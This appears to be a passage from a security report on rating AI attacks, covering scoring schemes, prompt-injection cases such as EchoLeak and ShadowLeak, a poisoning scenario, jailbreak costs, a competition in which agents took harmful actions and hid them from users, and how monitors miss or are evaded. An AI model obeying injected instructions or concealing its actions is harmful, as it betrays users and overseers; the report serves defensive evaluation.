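An attack using the same 250 documents can be rated anywhere from Basic to High, depending only on the time spent gaining access. Under the manual, evaluators use the lower-scoring combination when one factor can substitute for another, so the contributor's 9 points should stand if contributors count as possible attackers. But they may not count. Evaluations typically assume that administrators follow the security policy at all times, according to a note quoted by Common Criteria (2025) in a list of corrections to the standard.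 If a developer extended the same trust to its data contributors, the evaluator would instead score the attack that starts from the stolen account.

The expertise row is debatable too. The published poisoning experiment produced only gibberish, so making a model leak secrets on cue might take an expert, which would score 6 points instead of 3. That one judgement would raise the totals to 12, 14 and 25 and move each attacker up one band. According to the manual, its values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

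AI findings badly need that adjustment. The two AISI jailbreaks that took 10 minutes and 7 hours both score 0 for time, since each took less than a day. Finding B took 40 expert hours and is still rated Basic, with about 8 points: 1 for a week's work, 6 for an expert and 1 because the flagged queries carry a risk of detection. A difference of a few hours hardly matters when attackers may work for months on one chip, but among jailbreaks it separates casual users from committed ones, so a version for AI would need finer steps at the bottom of the time scale.

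The table also combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares the general manual with the smartcard method, which gives one set of points for identifying an attack and another for exploiting it. Critical knowledge is worth up to 9 points for identification but no more than 5 for exploitation. A similar split would suit Finding B, whose 8 points describe the person who develops the jailbreak. Someone who buys it needs no expertise in manipulating models and almost no time, and would score close to zero.

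The expertise row can't show which kind of skill an attack needs. When an attack needs two kinds, evaluators normally score only the one required at the higher level, but they may choose the top level if the fields are strictly different, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Virology and jailbreaking seem at least as different. But an attack that needs an expert in each would score only 2 points more than one that needs a single expert, and the total wouldn't show which skill was scarcer.

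### Attack feasibility in cars and AI assistants

The car industry has adapted the same method. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, an analyst rates the feasibility of an attack as high, medium, low or very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that high feasibility means low effort, so the scale runs opposite to the Common Criteria bands. The analyst can set the level by adding up attack-potential points, among other permitted methods. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) gives the bands as 0 to 13 points for high, 14 to 19 for medium, 20 to 24 for low, and 25 or more for very low.

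If time is scored as it is in Common Criteria, the contributor and the account thief in Finding C both rate high for feasibility, and the new hire rates low. Merging the bottom two bands removes a distinction that depended on two points, which is probably an improvement because the points are so rough.

ISO/SAE 21434 also lets analysts use the exploitability part of CVSS, or just the attacker's distance from the target, so they can get different answers from the same standard. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, cite research finding that the three methods are not equivalent or interchangeable. They also criticise the standard for setting no thresholds for action, so two companies can find the same risk and treat it differently.

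Röttgermann and colleagues tested whether analysts could leave out elapsed time, as an alternative method called HEAVENS does. Across all 256 combinations of the other four factors, the two methods gave the same feasibility level in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. But for the comparison they set the time score to half the sum of the other four scores, which excludes any attack that is slow but otherwise easy. For the new hire in Finding C, this formula would give 3.5 points for time instead of 15 and rate feasibility as high instead of low. Time can be left out only when it follows from the other factors, and the wait for a job has little to do with expertise or equipment.

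Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434 to AI assistants. They score six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and take the average. Five come from the car standard, and the sixth is how much the victim has to do. Their main attacks score 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise (a computing graduate), 3 for opportunity (any time), 2 for knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation (under a day) and 2 for user interaction (an everyday request, such as asking about upcoming meetings):

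(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A phishing attack scores 0 for interaction because the victim must also type in personal details, and this lowers its average to about 2.2, or "likely". Nassi and colleagues then combined likelihood with impact and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Nearly all the attacks had the same likelihood score, so the differences in risk came mostly from impact. Google deployed several defences after receiving the findings, and Nassi and colleagues estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

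The result is convincing for these attacks because the team carried them out on a working product, but the average would be unreliable for harder ones. An attack that requires knowledge of the assistant's secret implementation would score 0 for knowledge. If it were as easy as possible in every other way, its average would be 15/6, or 2.5 again, so it would also count as "very likely". An attack that required restricted spyware but nothing else would get the same score. Lacking one requirement can stop an attacker completely, but this is hard to see in the average when the other five factors are easy. Adding points has a milder form of the same problem. In Common Criteria, the attack that needs secret knowledge would receive 11 points, which puts it one band above the bottom.

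### RAND's five classes of attacker

Another approach is to start with the attacker and work out which attacks they could manage. The research organisation RAND did this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on how to stop thieves from copying a model. RAND's researchers worked with security experts to define five classes of operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes for the theft of design know-how.

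| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, and insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
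| 5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public expertise, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker. Each rating represents the rough chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company, so a class that makes many attempts is more likely to succeed. The experts agreed more about the first three classes than about the two most capable ones, whose methods are largely secret.

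FAR.AI's search could not rule out universal jailbreaks costing more than about $14,200. That is above a class 2 budget, but a class 3 group could pay for about 70 such searches. Failing to find a jailbreak at that price is therefore some evidence that lone attackers would fail too, but very little evidence that organised ones would.

The classes form a single scale, with each meant to include the abilities of those below it, but insiders don't fit it well. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and no hacking tools, but RAND puts them in class 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate. The existing contributor in Finding C would therefore also be in class 3, although the attack costs almost nothing and scores only Basic in Common Criteria. RAND's list of methods leaves out data poisoning because the list concerns theft.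 Both results are valid, since RAND grades the defence a company needs and Common Criteria grades the attacker's effort. But if a report gives only "class 3", readers may picture ten professionals with $1 million when one employee would be enough.

### Should secrecy count in the defender's favour?

Common Criteria scores an attack as harder when it depends on confidential knowledge. An attack that otherwise scores 9, the top of the Basic range, scores 20, which is High, if it also needs critical information. CVSS instead tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows the target well.

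The Common Criteria rule makes sense because its evaluators are measuring how hard an attack is to carry out. A developer who shares the details of a filter with only three people makes an attack harder, because the attacker may have to bribe an employee or break into a second system to learn how the filter works. If evaluators ignored this, they would rate an attack that anyone could attempt the same as one that needs inside help.

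The CVSS rule exists because one published score has to serve everyone who runs a product, and a scorer cannot know what each attacker has already learned. Secrets also tend to fail for everyone at once, because a single person can pass them on. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly argued that a protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers being ignorant of its design.

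The Common Criteria gives too much credit for secrecy when the secret is easy to leak. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even class 1 attackers could get a company's design know-how in several ways, including through former employees and exposed credentials. A brief conversation can reveal a valuable idea. The design of a safeguard is similar knowledge and probably leaks in the same ways. If it leaks, an attack graded High because of 11 points for secrecy drops to Basic, possibly without the developer knowing. A system prompt deserves even less credit, since attackers may be able to extract it by asking for it.

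The CVSS assumption is unrealistic when a tester had help that real attackers are unlikely to get. If AISI's testers needed to see a monitor's reasoning to find a jailbreak, a grader who assumes that every attacker can see that reasoning will overstate the danger from the public. Extending the assumption to the weights would be absurd for a hosted model, because an attacker who has the weights can usually run the model on their own hardware and doesn't need to get past the company's filters.

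For AI findings, a reasonable compromise is to count a secret as an obstacle to attackers only if the operator can replace it after a leak. An operator can change an alarm threshold or a password in minutes, so the old one soon stops being useful to an attacker. Redesigning a safeguard may take months, and until then any attacker who has learned how it works can use that knowledge.

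## What traces an attack leaves and who can see them

An attacker with the access, skill and knowledge for an attack may still get caught, and the chance of this depends on what records the attack leaves and who can read them. Attacks on an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as email and file storage) usually leave records with several parties, none of which holds them all.

### From the email to the harm

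In Finding A, an invented example, hidden instructions in an email make an office assistant send out its user's mail. We assume here that the user's employer deployed the assistant and a separate developer hosts the model behind it. The table follows the attack from the email's arrival to the harm, though details differ between products.

| Stage | Trace it can leave | User | Deploying company | Model developer |
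|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The email | Sees it, but perhaps not the hidden text | Can search the mailbox | Has the text only if it stores prompts |
| Classifier (a filter that looks for attacks) | A flag or a block | Sees it only if the product displays a warning | Sees it if it runs the filter or receives the alerts | Sees it if it runs the filter |
| Model output | The reply and any written reasoning | Sees the reply | Can store the reply, and perhaps a summary of the reasoning | Can store both in full |
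| Tool calls | A record that the assistant searched for mail and sent it | Sees it if the product has an activity history | Has it in the application's log | Can store the calls the model requested |
| Network traffic | A connection carrying the mail out | Rarely sees it | Sees it if the connection starts on its own systems | Sees it if the connection starts on the developer's systems |
| Changed files | A copy in the sent folder | Sees it by looking there | Can find it in the mail system's records | Usually sees nothing |
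| User's screen | An odd reply, or nothing unusual | Sees it | Learns of it if the user complains | Knows the text, but not how the app displayed it |

An attack can leave a trace that nobody recognises. The employer's log would show the assistant sending a message, which office assistants do routinely. Only the user knows that they never asked for it, and the user isn't reading the log. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that agents' activity histories are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Most users therefore judge what an agent did by its final reply, which comes from the model the attacker has manipulated.

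An operator has a better chance of detecting an attack if it combines several rows of the table, for example by comparing what the user asked for with the tool calls that followed. *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware's account of an attack on ChatGPT, recommends running such checks continuously. Radware sells protection for agents, but the advice fits the problem. The comparison requires one party to hold both records, so detection is harder when they are split between two companies, even if each keeps good logs.

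### A scale of detection difficulty

A grader can place an attack's detection difficulty on the following scale, where a higher level means harder to detect.

| Level | What happens | What would make detection easier |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Blocked and reported | The system stops the attack and tells someone who can act | Looking for variants that get past the block |
| 1. Alerts someone | The attack goes ahead, but a person receives a warning | A faster response |
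| 2. Logged and reviewed | Someone reads the relevant records regularly | More frequent review |
| 3. Logged but never reviewed | The records would reveal the attack, but nobody reads them | Staff or software to read them |
| 4. Logged but indistinguishable from normal use | Someone who read the records would see nothing wrong | More context, such as the user's original request |
| 5. Not logged | The operator handles the event but keeps no record of it | Switching on or repairing the logging |
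| 6. Outside any operator's sight | No operator could inspect the event | Very little |

Levels 2 to 5 resemble the intrusion-detection factor in an older risk-rating method from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The levels only give an order, so there is no basis for treating the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 5 to 6. How often a reviewer notices an attack and how many false alarms accompany those detections are measured separately.

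The grader has to name the operator a grade applies to, since an attack can be at level 5 for the employer and level 2 for the model developer. The grade should be based on the most noticeable trace that appears in time to limit harm. An alarm five minutes after a theft can't bring the data back but may prevent the next theft, so the grader should specify which harm the alarm could limit. A block that alerts nobody doesn't qualify for level 0, because the attacker can keep trying until something works.

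The clearest examples of level 6 are attacks that use downloaded weights. A person who runs an openly released or stolen model on their own computer may produce complete logs, but they own those logs and can delete them. The first outsiders to see any trace will probably be the victims of whatever the attacker does with the model's help. Even then, a hospital that finds an intruder in its network has no obvious way to tell that the intruder used a model.

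A hosted service that keeps no records can have nearly the same effect. Some providers agree not to store certain customers' prompts and answers, often for good privacy reasons. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, so an attack that triggers it may be at level 0 or 1. But if the filter misses the attack, the provider can't search for past uses when somebody reports the technique a month later. The company that deployed the model can still see the attack if it kept its own copy of the conversation.

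### Missing records in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the summer of 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file for a user without recording the access in the customer's audit log. Zack Korman found the problem on 4 July while working on a Pistachio security product that depended on the log, and he describes it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through confidential files and left no record of which ones. Entries could also go missing by accident, so the log was unreliable for honest users too.

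Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Pistachio describes an empty log, heise online's *AI assistant* reports an empty log entry, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says that events were recorded but their contents were incomplete. An investigator might therefore have seen that somebody used Copilot, but not which file it read.

Microsoft rated the problem "important", one step below "critical", and told Korman that a full fix would be in place by 18 August. It did not issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, and told Pistachio it had no plans to notify customers. Microsoft said customers would get the fix automatically and did not need to do anything.

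That is a good reason not to ask customers to install an update, but some of them still had work to do, because fixing the logging doesn't recreate the missing entries. A company that had cleared an employee in July because the log showed no access to a leaked file had reason to reopen the case, and a hospital relying on the log to meet privacy rules had reason to reconsider its records. The gap may also have lasted much longer than the six weeks between Korman's report and the fix, since Pistachio notes that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had told Microsoft about it a year earlier.

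The gap raised the difficulty of detecting an insider who read files through Copilot to level 5, while the employer still believed it was level 2 or 3. It mainly affected other findings, because it made any attack that involved reading files through Copilot harder to investigate.

A grader can't assume that a log works because the product documentation describes one. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, including changes to who could use an agent and how users had to sign in. In October, Microsoft (2025) announced that its Microsoft 365 audit logs would begin recording administrators' management of Copilot agents by default. Since what an operator can see changes from month to month, a grader can check a log by performing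 the action, looking for the entry and dating the result.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider extract company data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click anything, only to keep using Copilot as usual. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. Ravia (2025) adds in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker could keep the email out of the sources Copilot cited, so the employee would have had no reason to look for the email. Ravia's team at Aim Security, which discovered the attack, knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent it.

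For the customer, EchoLeak was at about level 4. The email remained in the mailbox and the reply existed, but neither looked like a theft. Microsoft was better placed to notice, because the data left through one of its own services. It fixed the problem on its servers in May 2025, four months after Aim Security's report, and said that no customers had been affected. The reliability of that statement depends on which records Microsoft had kept and searched. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records two different CVSS severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

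ShadowLeak sent data out from OpenAI's own servers, whereas in EchoLeak the victim's own application made the outgoing request. ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour compiling a report from the web and from connected accounts such as Gmail. A single email could make the agent send personal details from the inbox to an attacker. Because the traffic came from OpenAI's servers, the employer's network monitoring and browser controls could not intercept it, and the user's screen showed no sign of the leak.

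Radware calls the leak invisible to the user and to the employer's defences. This description does not cover OpenAI, which ran both the agent and its browsing tool and could have logged every address the agent opened. A finding like this needs at least two grades, around level 5 for the employer and somewhere from 1 to 5 for OpenAI, depending on what OpenAI recorded and reviewed. When an employer moves its agents onto a provider's servers, much of the evidence moves there too, and the employer may depend on the provider to tell it about an attack.

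The email would still have been in the victim's mailbox, where the employer could search for it once they knew what to look for. Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates the publication to 18 September, so for three months customers didn't know to search. There is no public evidence that anyone used ShadowLeak against real victims, but because the attack is so hard to see, this is weaker evidence that no one was attacked than it would be for an attack that sets off alarms.

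### Whether users notice

A public competition tested how often an attack on an agent stays hidden from its user. Gray Swan ran it with AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, and several AI companies, and published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from 2025 in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved assistants with tools such as email or shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

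In each scenario, the agent was doing a harmless task and read material that the participant partly controlled, such as an email or a web page. The attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one example, an agent checking for urgent mail marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary, so the user would miss the deadline.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) tested attacks in 41 scenarios. In most of them, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action the attacker wanted, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it concealed the attack. Every score had to pass a threshold of 7. Seven scenarios checked only the action and two checked only the reply, so the paper slightly overstates the rule when it says that an attack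 counted only if it also stayed hidden.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The success rate was highest against assistants with tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The table separates the two parts of success for four models. For the Claude models, the values in the middle column are calculated from the other two columns.

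| Model | Successful attempts | Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action | Share of those in which the reply also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | About 16% | About 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | About 3% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | About 3% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | About 2% | 24% |

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini took the harmful action about eight times as often, and when it did, its replies hid this from the user about twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to obey an attacker is at least partly independent of its tendency to hide this from the user.

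Opus 4.5 took the harmful action about 2% of the time, roughly four times its 0.5% success rate. If the action does its damage immediately, as a payment or a leaked document would, the 2% figure is the right one for estimating harm. A grader who started from 0.5% and then lowered the grade because users notice some attacks would count detection twice, since the success rate already accounts for it.

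The last column probably understates how many attacks stayed hidden, because some scenarios also required the reply to mislead the user in a particular way, and a reply that concealed the attack could still fail that requirement. An attack could also count as hidden even if the user learned that the agent had done something. In one coding scenario, a reply could earn full marks by presenting a destructive command as helpful maintenance, an explanation that an experienced programmer might see through.

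The competition tested only what users see in the reply, so its results don't measure how often an employer or developer would catch the same attacks. The organisers asked providers to switch off their additional filters, which might have blocked or flagged some attempts. Participants could also read the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn with the agent.

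Newer models are better at resisting the attack itself. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, in which attackers who were allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for these attacks.

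A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate for 15 attempts. Retrying therefore helps attackers less than independence would predict, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who fails 15 times also leaves 15 pieces of evidence, but these help defenders only if somebody examines failed attempts.

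### Noisy development, quiet use

Developing an attack often leaves more traces than using it. Radware's early attempts at ShadowLeak failed because the agent refused or ChatGPT's restrictions stopped it, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests. The researchers presumably ran those attempts on accounts they controlled, so OpenAI could have seen the failures, but an employer attacked with the finished version would not have. The best chance to catch such an attack may therefore be during development, when the AI provider can see it but the eventual victim can't.

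An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. An attacker could therefore have made all the conspicuous failed attempts on Opus and sent only finished attacks to a competitor's model. The evidence of development would then have been with Anthropic, and the competitor would have had to recognise the attack from its use alone.

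Developing an attack on a downloaded model would leave no evidence with any operator, but the competition suggests that such attacks rarely work on the best-defended models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, whose weights anyone can download, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise reports that attacks carry over from robust models to weaker ones but seldom the other way. However, participants were only trying to beat the model they were attacking, and someone who set out to build a transferable attack might do better.

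The three invented findings need separate grades for preparation and use:

- **Finding A, the email injection**, is at level 4 in use, because its only trace is an ordinary log line. An average of three failed emails precede each success, however, and each stays in a mailbox. If one recipient reports an email, the employer can search for the rest, and any copies that the assistants haven't yet read become much easier to catch.
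- **Finding B, the universal jailbreak**, produces 300 flagged queries in 40 hours of development, or one every eight minutes. That is level 1 if the flags reach a person promptly and level 3 if they pile up unread. Someone who buys the finished jailbreak triggers none of these flags. If the developer stores conversations, a reader could still recognise a request for help with a cyber attack, so use is at level 3. If nobody stores them, it is at level 5.
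- **Finding C, the poisoned training data**, can be caught before training, while the 250 documents sit in the dataset. They are at level 3 if a reviewer would recognise them and nobody looks, and at level 4 if they resemble ordinary text. The finding specifies no trace after training, which puts the later leaks at level 5.

A grader should question a claim like the one in Finding C. An agent has to leak secrets through a channel such as a reply or a tool call, and the operator can usually record both. With those records, the leaks might move to level 3 or 4. If the developer releases the weights, however, it can't see leaks on other people's machines, and those people may not know to look for a trigger.

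## Measuring the chance that an attack is noticed

An attack's level on the trace scale shows where the evidence would be, but not how often or how quickly an operator finds it. Testers can measure both, although AI companies have published few results.

### Detection in time to prevent harm

The usual measure is the detection rate, or recall, the share of attacks that a monitor flags. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions flagged, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every attack. Testers therefore compare monitors at the same false-alarm rate. They also measure time to detection, in hours or attack steps, and the share of attacks that the operator detects before the harm is done.

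Only the share of attacks stopped before they do harm should lower a severity grade. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks that try to steal data. The monitor flags 90, and the operator acts on 60 of those flags, 25 of them before any data leaves. The detection rate is 90%, but the expected harm from an attack falls by only 25%. The other 35 responses come after data has been stolen.

The time available to detect and stop an attack varies widely. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone seeking a model's help with a chemical or biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic could often adjust its filters against a new jailbreak within one to ten days, so a flag on the first day might well be early enough. The ShadowLeak attack finished within a single ChatGPT research task, so a flag the next morning would have been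 too late.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether monitors flag misuse at the right moment. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others an agent obeyed a prompt injection. For each harmful transcript, they marked a window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. The table gives results for four monitors, all running on the same model, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts.

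| What the monitor does | Split-up tasks flagged | Flagged within the window | Injections flagged | Flagged within the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each agent message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads the conversation and judges its overall intent | 96% | 17% | No usable setting | No usable setting |
| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
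| Picks out relevant passages, then judges them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor with the highest detection rate on split-up tasks had the worst timing, and its false alarm rate on injections never fell below 63%. A detection rate measured on one kind of attack can therefore be useless for estimating how likely a monitor is to notice another kind.

Nearly all the badly timed flags on split-up tasks came too early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because the agent had not yet done anything harmful. That is too strict for rating severity, since an early flag that ends the session prevents the harm. But counting every early flag as a success is also risky, because a human reviewer might see a harmless preparatory step and let the session continue. The share of attacks stopped in time is therefore probably between the two columns.

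These results are probably better than a real operator would get. One model wrote all the transcripts, and nobody in them was trying to evade the monitor. The in-window figures also use the alarm threshold that worked best on the test data. Fixing the threshold in advance lowered those figures by about 12 percentage points on average for split-up tasks.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

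Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in 100,000 is an attack, and the monitor flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless sessions. In 100,000 sessions it will flag 0.9 attacks on average and about 100 harmless sessions. If b is the share of sessions that are attacks, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged session is an attack is

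rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

which here is about 0.9%. Improving the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one harmless session in 111,000. At the 10% rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, each real flag would come with more than 10,000 false ones.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting network intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

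A log's usefulness depends on how many false alarms it contains. A service with a million sessions a day would have ten attacks at this rate, and its monitor would produce nine real flags and 1,000 false ones. If each flag takes five minutes to review, reading them all would take 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. Two reviewers could read 192. If they chose flags at random, they would find about 1.7 of the ten attacks, so the operator would detect 17% of attacks even though the monitor flags 90%. Reading the most suspicious flags first would help, depending on how well the monitor ranks them. The unread flags would still be useful in a later investigation, but they wouldn't help the operator stop an attack that day.

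Operators can avoid the review queue by blocking flagged requests automatically. False alarms then interrupt users' sessions instead of taking up reviewers' time. Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms for Claude Fable 5 by widening what it calls the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its filters block anyway. Automatic blocking can stop an attack before any harm occurs, but an attack success rate measured with blocking on already includes this effect.

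Closing an account is harder to justify on one flag that has a 99% chance of being false than on several flags, which are much better evidence. If the monitor flags 30% of an attacker's attempts, the attacker has a 62% chance of collecting at least three flags in ten attempts. An innocent user with a 0.1% chance of a false flag per session would have about a one-in-eight-million chance of collecting three in ten sessions if false alarms were independent. They often aren't, because a security researcher may set off the same alarm every working day. OpenAI sends accounts that reach set risk thresholds for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review. It acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

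Published detection figures rarely allow this kind of calculation. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test set, but it gives no false-alarm rate with these figures.

Even a published false-alarm rate can mislead. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence that, in a single run, had a detection rate of either 94.77% or 0.80% and a false-alarm rate of either 11.70% or 1.51%, apparently depending on whether sending a case to a reviewer counts as detecting it. Neither pair of figures shows that the defence sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, which would rule it out for most operators. A grader should ask what share of traffic a monitor refers to people and how much of it they read.

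### What a flag costs the attacker

Detection can also make an attack more expensive. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. Now suppose the operator flags each attempt with probability q, and each flag costs the attacker L, perhaps the price of replacing a banned account. Each attempt then costs c + qL on average, and the attacker still needs 1/p attempts per success, so the expected cost per success is

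(c + qL)/p

With c = $0.10 and p = 0.02, a success takes 50 attempts on average and costs $5. If q = 0.3 and L = $20, those attempts also draw 15 flags, which cost $300 and raise the total to $305. The table shows how easily that total can fall.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Flags have no consequences | 0.10 / 0.02 | $5 |
| Every flag costs the attacker $20 | (0.10 + 0.3 × 20) / 0.02 | $305 |
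| The operator acts on one flag in ten | (0.10 + 0.03 × 20) / 0.02 | $35 |
| A replacement account costs 50 cents | (0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50) / 0.02 | $12.50 |
| The attacker first spends $5 rehearsing on a private copy, and live attempts then work half the time | 5 + (0.10 + 0.3 × 20) / 0.5 | $17.20 |

The formula assumes that p, q and L stay the same from one attempt to the next and that the attacker can always pay L and continue. Some attackers can't continue, such as an employee who attacks an assistant through their only work account, so the average cost of $305 doesn't apply to them. With the same p and q, and if success and flagging are independent, that employee has about a 4% chance of succeeding before the first flag.

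The formula also fails when the operator repairs the weakness, because p then drops to around zero and the attacker has to find a new technique. Losing a technique can cost much more than losing an account. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its filters, only four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons, taking an average of about 50 hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, repeating that work would cost about $5,000.

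Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, had already argued that researchers misstate the cost of an attack when they count all queries equally. They studied attacks on image filters, where researchers had been competing to reduce the total number of queries. An attacker pays little for a query that passes unnoticed, but a flagged one can lead to a suspended account. Their cost formula is

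cost = total queries × c + flagged queries × L

Dividing this by the number of successes gives the formula above. The filter flagged at least half the queries in every existing attack examined.

Attacks are usually compared by how many queries they need, but the one that needs fewer can be flagged more often. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, one attack needed 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172. Another needed 311 queries, of which the filter flagged only 79. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, as Facebook did, the first attack would use up 25 accounts and the second 12.

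Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query cost an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio applies to social media in 2023 and shouldn't be used for AI services. Their more lasting advice is to report total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply their own cost estimates.

The value of L can matter more than the number of flags. Finding B, the invented universal jailbreak, cost $6,000 to develop, including labour, and drew 300 flags. If each flag cost the developer a $20 account, the total would double to $12,000. If the operator closed an account only after 30 flags, the developer would lose ten accounts, worth $200 in total.

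For Finding A, the email injection, L may be close to zero because the flag would appear on the account of the employee whose assistant followed the email's instructions. Closing that account would punish the victim. The attacker loses something only if the operator blocks the sender or fixes the weakness.

### Monitoring across accounts

Cheap replacement accounts help an attacker less if the operator can link a new account to the old one's activity. Researchers have recently tested monitors that look for related requests across many conversations and users.

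In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied cyber attacks divided among several accounts so that each conversation looked like ordinary work. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. Their own monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model for closer review. They hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

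With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false-alarm rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. The ordinary monitor caught 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with false-alarm rates of about 1.5%. The new monitor also caught attacks up to about 30% sooner, measured in the attacker's steps.

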